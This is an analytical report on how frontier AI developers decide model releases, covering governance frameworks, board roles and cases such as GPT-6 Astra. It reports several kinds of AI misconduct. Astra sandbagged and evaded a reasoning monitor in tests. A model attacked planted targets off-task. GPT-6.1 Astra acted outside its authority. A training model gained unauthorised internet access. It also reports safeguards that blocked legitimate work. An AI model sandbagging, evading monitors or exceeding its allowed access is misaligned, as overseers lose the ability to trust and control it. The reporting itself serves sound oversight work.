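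OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the start of December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, linked the framework's name to the April 2025 announcement. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework as combining automated tests with deeper expert assessments, which is Version 2's method. Version 2 therefore probably remains in force, alongside OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework.

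Version 2 is least complete for models as capable as Astra. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not promise to. It had not done so when it classed Astra as Critical, and the detailed examples of safeguards in Version 2 are for the High level. OpenAI decides when a model has reached Critical. Development must then halt until the necessary safeguards are specified, and OpenAI also writes that specification. It set out the safeguards needed for Astra in the September post, so the fullest public account of the Critical standard concerns a single model.

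OpenAI's most recent description of the review process is also looser than Version 2. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI said that it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage from research to release, and that its "determinations may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group (SAG)". The SSC may also oversee them. But under Version 2, SAG reviews the relevant reports for every covered deployment.

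The word "may" could mean that SAG's review has become optional, or simply that some determinations go to SAG and others do not. The post covers early research and internal use as well as release, and Version 2 does not send every decision at those stages to SAG. A blog post also does not amend the framework. Still, the post does not identify who makes the determinations, and it omits that SAG must assess a covered model before its release and that the chief executive can overrule SAG.

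Altman has since proposed a standard that would not depend on one company's judgement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before its models passed each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would leave less room for interpretation than "sufficiently minimize", but Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits, and OpenAI has not adopted it as a rule for its own releases.

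## Who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Anthropic requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to agree on a release, whereas OpenAI requires only one person's approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, seems to let either of them stop a release by refusing to approve it. However, the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them, so the strength of this check depends largely on how freely the RSO can refuse the chief executive.

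The approval procedure applies to the periodic Risk Reports, not to individual models, and Anthropic can release new models between reports. If a new model is much more capable, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it, but the procedure does not cover that analysis. For a release between reports, the only approver named in the policy is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whose duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". The chief executive presumably also takes part in any large launch.

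The gap matters more for the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), because the executives' duty to send them decisions promptly also applies only to Risk Reports. For a model released between reports, the trustees would depend on the regular briefings the policy promises them, and the directors would depend on whatever the executives chose to tell them. If staff start using a risky new model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how the company decided to allow this and whether the decision still appears reasonable.

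### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Besides approving releases and interpreting the policy, Anthropic's RSO checks whether major contracts are consistent with it and whether its implementation has enough resources. OpenAI's chief executive holds several of these powers alone. Anthropic's arrangement at least makes one senior person responsible for applying the policy, but it also allows that person to approve a release, interpret the relevant rule, and receive the complaint that the release broke it.

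Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach of the company's safety framework anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one board member must receive it. The board also receives quarterly updates on all such reports and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. No equivalent rule covers complaints about the chief executive, although he and the RSO approve the same decisions.

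The policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". It does not specify who appoints the RSO, who the RSO reports to, or who can dismiss them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder can probably refuse the chief executive more easily than a hired compliance officer could. But a chief science officer helps build the models he assesses, and the co-founders could gain a lot from the company's success. They will also jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the planned share offering, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

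Anthropic's policy does not prevent the company from appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) whose pay and promotion the chief executive controls, so any independence an RSO has depends on who is appointed.

### When the board and the trust must approve

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The way executives present their case can affect whether this rule applies.

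Suppose one of Anthropic's models could help somebody build a weapon, its safeguards would stop most but not all attempts, and a rival already sells a similar model. In their report, the executives could defend the release mainly by describing the safeguards and mention the rival near the end, or they could open with the rival. The evidence would be the same either way, but only the report that opened with the rival would clearly need approval from the board and the trust.

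The policy doesn't name anyone to judge whether the role of marginal risk is "major", so by default the two executives would decide whether they needed permission.

Anthropic avoided this problem elsewhere in the same document. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that it is. The clause on marginal risk has no similar provision. Adding one would let the trust insist on its right to approve a decision without first persuading the executives that the right applied.

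In practice, the executives would find it hard to fully hide their reliance on marginal risk. When Anthropic judges that the absolute risk across the industry is high, and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must state in the report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected the assessment, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Directors and trustees could use this material to dispute the executives' classification. But they would normally receive the report after the executives had approved it, and the policy gives them no way to suspend a release during a dispute.

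Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the share offering. The safety policy gives the committee no role of its own and refers only to the board as a whole.

### When Anthropic promises to delay

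Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company can still choose to pause, and under its current policy it commits to a delay in two situations.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk from its own model is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.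 Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor.

Both promises depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic uses for a model that it concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross the threshold by meeting either of two tests. The first is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

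In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company moving at double speed would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to reach that speed, because twice as much research effort may not produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic came close to this threshold in the summer of 2026. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw a private version of the report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had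 already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. The policy leaves the conclusion to the company, even when a case is close enough for careful people to disagree.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion. In a 10 November filing for its share offering, which Zinner quotes, it announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published a system card (a report on one model's abilities and risks) for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the card, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true,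 since the card covers a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

The two statements expose an ambiguity in the rules for delay, which apply to highly capable models. If Anthropic can meet the threshold through its general pace of progress, it might have done so without having a highly capable model, and so without triggering either promise. But under the policy, the threshold is also intended to reflect the definition of highly capable models, which suggests that meeting it should coincide with having such a model. The RSO must again decide how to interpret the policy. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

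At this level of capability, Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer have rules for internal use that employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", could not easily get around. Anthropic lists this among the industry-wide recommendations that it cannot commit to following alone.

### The trust and outside reviewers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained two powers over outside review in April 2026. It can request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic, which selects the reviewers, needs the trust's approval to appoint them. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, which excludes teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like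 Anthropic.

Unless the trust requests one, a full external review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. The trust can decide on its own that a report is significantly redacted, but it cannot declare a model highly capable. The ambiguity left by the November filing therefore affects the right to an external review as well as the promises to delay.

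Outside reviewers also become involved late, since Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust. It asks them to publish comments within 30 days, so the public could read the review about five weeks after the executives approved the report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. Even then, the reviewers could only criticise a decision, and somebody inside the company would have to act on the criticism.

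METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey about the use of models. When METR reviewed the August report, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material. Readers can therefore learn that evidence is missing, but they still can't weigh it.

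None of this shows that the trust has used its new power to demand an outside audit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the August report, noted that the trust had not asked for one. METR did review the report, as part of a wider assessment for which Anthropic had given it access to private data. The trustees, who have not had to publish a reason, may have been satisfied with what they saw or may have expected METR's work to cover the need.

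### Changing Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's executives would find it harder to loosen their own rules than OpenAI's chief executive would, because Anthropic's board must approve any change that its chief executive and RSO propose. But the board only has to consult the trust, and can approve a change even if the trustees disagree. The trust's powers over outside review come from the policy, so the board could also remove those powers by changing it. The board might hesitate to do so, because the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

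Anthropic must publish each new version of its safety framework on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give advance notice, so it could publish a looser rule and release a model under it the same day, as long as the board had approved. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, most with fairly small changes. Version 3.4 appears to have still been current in mid-November. According to Zinner, the latest dated entry on the company's policy page at that time was the August Risk Report.

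Small changes in wording can decide whether a rule applies. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying it wanted to track the threat more closely. The earlier threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people who wanted to build such weapons, The Next Web reported, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The same finding could have met the earlier one.

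Before the July revision, Anthropic promised fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted versions to the rest. It attributed the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, which are fair reasons. Two hundred informed readers are still a considerable check, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

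### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Other large developers tend to assign the decision to a committee or a group of executives, and few explain how that group decides. The rules below come from frameworks the companies published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so a later version may give the decision to somebody else.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to giving reviewers a veto. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, the company can release it generally only after an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The February 2025 version listed three examples of bodies that could review the company's response to a dangerous model: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and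 Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

On paper, this is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement, because the company needs a favourable finding, not just advice. The framework does not specify who sits on the councils, which of them must review a given model, or whether Google's chief executive can overrule them. A council of senior managers who answer to the chief executive might act much like OpenAI's advisers. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has no stated role in the decision.

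Meta's Frontier AI Framework assigns the release decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta does not name the team's members. It commits not to release a model at the high risk level and to stop developing one at the critical level, but the same team reviews the assessment that determines the level. The framework gives Meta's board no role in the decision.

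Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, staff send test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates, who make the final decision. The recommendation has to argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework. The company's general arrangements for internal audit and board oversight also cover the framework, but it does not give the board a decision on individual models.

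Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, if a model exceeds one of the company's thresholds, the evaluation team reports to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president has a direct interest in the launch, but the other two are outside the development team. Senior leadership must then approve the safeguards and review the evidence that they work before deciding whether to launch. Amazon does not specify which leader makes the final decision or mention a board vote.

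xAI's Risk Management Framework gives the least detail about who decides. It makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks and allows the company to shut down a system temporarily if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. It does not identify who approves a release, whether a risk owner can block one, or what the board does. With no approver named, the decision probably rests with the chief executive, Elon Musk, or whomever he chooses.

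| Developer and framework | Who makes the final decision | Power to stop a release | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a designate | The Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release | Can reverse a decision, and its committee can review one |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the RSO | Either can apparently refuse approval; the board and the LTBT can refuse when marginal risk plays a major role | Usually told afterwards; approves changes to the policy |
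| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An "appropriate" governance body | The body can find the safety case inadequate | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | An unnamed leadership team | No separate veto | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | No separate veto | General oversight |
| Amazon, 2025 | Senior leadership | No separate veto | Not stated |
| xAI, 2025 | Not stated | The company can shut a system down; no named person can block a release | Not stated |

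OpenAI gives its board the clearest power over individual decisions, but it also gives its chief executive the most freedom below the board. Anthropic, by contrast, divides the executive decision and involves the board only for a particular kind of argument. The other five companies' frameworks are so vague about who should approve a release that an outsider would struggle to show that the wrong person had done so.

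### How outsiders have scored these arrangements

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies, giving each a percentage score on 65 criteria. The criteria were grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%, and Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already present in the others' frameworks.

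One criterion was whether the company had a dedicated executive in charge of risk. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force at the time, and the later rewrite kept the position. The score is good evidence that Anthropic has a position most of its competitors lack, but it does not show whether the person holding it could withstand pressure from the chief executive.

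Seven of the twelve companies also scored 0% on internal audit. An internal auditor checks whether managers follow the company's own rules, and normally reports to the board so that those managers cannot suppress the findings. This matters for executive discretion because a director who hears only from the people who approved a release is unlikely to discover that they skipped a step. Anthropic now promises regular internal reviews and, roughly once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a poor decision that went through the proper steps would pass.

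These scores measure only what companies have written down. Microsoft or Google may have stricter internal procedures than their frameworks describe, and a company with an excellent framework may ignore it. The scores are more informative about whether outsiders could hold a company to its published commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The institute supplements public documents with a company survey and asks a panel of experts to grade the companies. In the winter 2025 edition, no company received an overall grade above C+. In its survey answers, which appear in the institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic said it had a whistleblowing policy that was not public and that it expected to share more in the near future.

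The winter Index's answer on how Anthropic staff can report breaches of the safety policy is now out of date. In March 2026 Anthropic posted revised rules on such reports and on retaliation, which added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The safety policy now also sets out who receives reports and what the board is told about them. Anthropic is therefore more open on this point than the winter Index suggests.

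## How the powers have been used: release decisions from 2022 to 2026

The earliest disputes over who could release an OpenAI model came before the company had a safety framework. At the time, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board responsible for reviewing major new models before either company released them.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without first getting the joint safety board's review. Kevin Roose reported the test in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), a New York Times article, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had and that the joint board had not reviewed it. OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, according to Keach Hagey's *The Secrets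 and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article. An employee told one of them about it as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

Hagey described two more disputes. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version, did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

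If Hagey's account is right, Altman did not need to override the joint board on GPT-4 Turbo, because he could claim that its review was unnecessary. The directors could have objected to any of these decisions, but they depended on Altman for the facts.

The Indian test is the best supported of the three disputes, because Microsoft confirmed it despite having good reason not to. The other two rest on recollections of private exchanges, and many of the participants took sides in the conflict that led to Altman's dismissal in November 2023. None of this evidence shows that the models were unsafe to release.

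### The testing of GPT-4o

The beta version of OpenAI's framework was already in force when the company released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's tests into about a week to meet its launch date. Their article, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, relied largely on anonymous sources. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team agreed the schedule had been tight but said a week had been enough to complete the tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded the launch had been stressful for its staff.

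OpenAI published the results in August and rated GPT-4o medium risk overall. The model narrowly scored medium for persuasion and scored low in the other categories. By those grades, OpenAI kept its promise. The complaint was about the reliability of the grades, and the framework set a maximum grade but no minimum testing time. The framework gave the decision to the chief executive, but the reporting does not establish what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended or what the directors knew. OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) two weeks after the launch.

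Testing did not slow down afterwards. In April 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". In Version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it relied on automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often, and that it used slower, deeper studies to check those tests. This arrangement is sensible if the deeper studies keep pace with the launches. But a chief executive who sets a launch date can still decide in practice how much evidence his advisers will have.

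### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic's decisions are easier to trace because the company keeps a public log of changes to its policy. The log also lists some failures to follow the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the limit to six months in the new version of the policy. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

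The amendment of 14 May 2025 was much more awkward because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the company applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a stricter set of protections for models that might help somebody build a biological or similar weapon, and it includes a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. The old wording of the standard excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working under the control of a state. Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision.

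Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the next day that the change was larger than it sounded. On his reading, Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights from an employee who already had some access to the systems that process them. Many technical staff at an AI company could have such access.

Anthropic's rules required its board to approve the amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so the directors presumably knew about it. The log records neither a reason for the change nor the trustees' views, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard or merely found it ambiguous. There is a fair case for the new wording, because stopping a skilled employee who has legitimate access is among the hardest problems in security. But Anthropic could have made that case six weeks earlier, when it published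 another set of amendments at the end of March. Making the change so close to the launch gave outsiders good reason to suspect that Anthropic had fitted the standard to its existing security.

The rewrite of February 2026, which replaced the old scheme and removed the pledge to pause, was a much larger change. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on those assessments alone.

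Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company would do little good if its rivals carried on. Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), made this argument to Billy Perrigo of Time in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Another argument for the change is that when crossing a threshold obliges a company to stop, everyone who judges the threshold has a reason to find that the model falls just short of it. A looser rule makes it easier for the company to be candid about what its models can do.

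Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Perrigo that he worried about the loss of firm thresholds because danger might build up gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. The argument about rivals also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge despite having rivals. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. By 2026, Anthropic was closer to having to keep that promise and had less hope that other developers or governments would adopt similar rules.

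There is strong evidence of what changed and who was responsible, because Anthropic published both versions and the board had to approve the new one. In April, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. That freedom has some value, but it is not a promise that outsiders can hold the company to.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was the hardest test so far of Version 2 of its framework. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and to have sufficient safeguards in place during development. OpenAI can end the halt by specifying a standard for safeguards, but it needs working safeguards to meet the second requirement.

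OpenAI set out the order of events in four posts, beginning with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and ending with *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion about Astra | Work on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out the Critical level | OpenAI pauses the Astra work that does not meet new security requirements |
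| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Many Astra workloads remain paused, while others continue under the new requirements |
| 28 August | No new conclusion announced | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Some small experimental runs remain on hold |
| 3 September | As on 1 September | OpenAI begins the release |

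OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident rather than to the duty to halt.

### Whether the duty to halt applied

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This was less than a halt, but OpenAI could defend it because it had a suspicion and not yet a finding. Version 2 of the framework has a separate requirement for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. They need additional safeguards during development, which is roughly what Astra got in August.

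The defence is less consistent with how OpenAI treated the same model's biology abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra exceeded the preset scores on three of four biology tests. OpenAI suspected that two of those tests had become too easy to be informative, but as a precaution it still treated Astra as High. If it had been equally cautious about cybersecurity on 7 August, it would have treated Astra as Critical from that day, and the duty to halt would have applied.

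Such a halt might have been very short. On 7 August OpenAI also listed the controls it was introducing, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. The halt could have ended that same day if the list counted as specifying the safeguards. If the clause required more detail, the most likely end date is 18 August, when OpenAI described stronger requirements that it had defined and begun to put in place. Some Astra work continued between the two dates.

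By 1 September the point no longer mattered, because OpenAI had announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had finished most of the work that the Critical label was supposed to trigger before it applied the label.

### How strong the finding was

OpenAI had to use judgement to reach its finding, and it seems to have done so cautiously. Its experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised the work without offering ideas. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a version of the browser that lacked some of the public version's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

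Irregular, an outside security company, got more modest results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 problems in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems.

One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI did not argue that one browser and one operating system were too few to count as "many", though it could have. But it considered the safeguards ready by 1 September, so the label was much less of a burden then than it would have been in early August.

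### What OpenAI had specified, and who approved it

OpenAI listed several safeguards against attackers who might use the model, including training it to refuse, automatic misuse detection, stricter limits for risky-looking accounts, and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The company warned that these safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI relied on alignment training and on monitors that could interrupt unauthorised actions to protect against harm by the model itself.

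Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve, although other safeguards might have caught them. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low, even though its staff are supposed to set a required level of performance for each safeguard under Version 2. Its internal testers were still carrying out a new round of attacks at the time.

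The evidence on alignment has a similar weakness. In one test, OpenAI planted tempting targets around a very hard hacking task to see whether a model would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

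OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When testers instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could also see the model's actions were much better at catching sabotage, and Astra was following instructions in these tests. Still, OpenAI judged Astra to be below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and hidden abilities could make that kind of judgment wrong.

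The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release. It found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether the model would succeed. The institute said that it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. The complaint about GPT-4o was also about limited testing time, but in Astra's case the testers themselves put the problem on record.

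Releasing Astra despite these findings meant accepting some residual risk. Under Version 2, that decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates, after advice from SAG. OpenAI named nobody in its posts of 1 and 3 September. It wrote that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient, but did not mention what SAG recommended or whether the SSC reviewed the decision. According to Axios, Amelia Glaese, the vice-president of research, presented the finding to reporters, but that does not show that she approved it. Altman probably did, since the framework gives him the decision by default. It is unclear what the directors knew.

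### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

OpenAI most likely interpreted its rule to allow Astra's release, rather than openly breaking or changing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it assessed Astra. OpenAI still released the model under the old text. It justified the release by Astra's own safeguards and did not use the exception for rivals' models.

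Whether OpenAI met the rule depends on what counts as "specified". The company had described a substantial set of controls by 1 September, and if describing what it was doing for Astra is enough, it complied. On a stricter reading, it needed a standard set before the decision, with performance thresholds that could also be applied to later models, and it had not published one. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after the release, OpenAI issued guidelines for safer reinforcement learning and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It may have had a fuller standard internally, and publishing it would answer much of this criticism.

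The stricter reading seems closer to the purpose of the clause. A duty to stop until safeguards are specified is useful mainly because it separates setting the standard from judging whether the model meets it. OpenAI did both at once for Astra, under pressure to release it, so the clause constrained the company less than its wording suggests. That doesn't make the decision wrong. OpenAI did delay the release, used stronger safeguards than before, and published unflattering results.

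### Models held back

Executives have also used their discretion to hold models back. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had held the model back.

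This decision fits Version 2 quite well. Under that version, one argument OpenAI can make for a model's safety is that it consistently follows instructions, and a model that acts outside its authority undermines that argument. But it isn't public whether SAG advised against the release or Altman acted before it could. The decision would count as restraint in either case, but it would show that the advisers had influence only if they had advised against the release.

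In another incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. InfoCom reported that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

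There is less evidence for Meta's case. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited the delay while suggesting that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team would have made the decision. Zuckerberg had an interest in showing that companies could restrain themselves, and it can be hard to distinguish a safety delay from an ordinary engineering delay. Meta may well have delayed the launch for safety, but his statement alone is not enough to establish that.

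### What these cases can show

These decisions became public for different reasons. The GPT-4 disputes became known after the people involved had fallen out, and the complaints about GPT-4o came from employees speaking anonymously. Anthropic's amendments are public because it publishes every version of its policy. Nearly everything known about Astra comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the release as careful.

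The cases can therefore show that a power exists and how somebody used it, but not how often it is used or whether executives usually act with restraint. If a chief executive rejected his advisers' recommendation, released the model and no harm followed, an outsider would find little evidence of it. Companies have more reason to announce a delay for safety, but some delays must also go unannounced, because a company may not want rivals to know that a model is in trouble.

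None of the cases includes a record of Altman rejecting a recommendation from SAG. For Astra, the lack of a record is weak evidence that he did not reject one. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of what SAG recommended, and in 2024 they were willing to talk to reporters about a launch they thought was rushed, so a serious objection might have leaked. A leak would be much less likely if SAG had softened its advice to suit the launch date, or if leadership had decided without asking for SAG's advice.

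## Arguments for and against one final decision-maker

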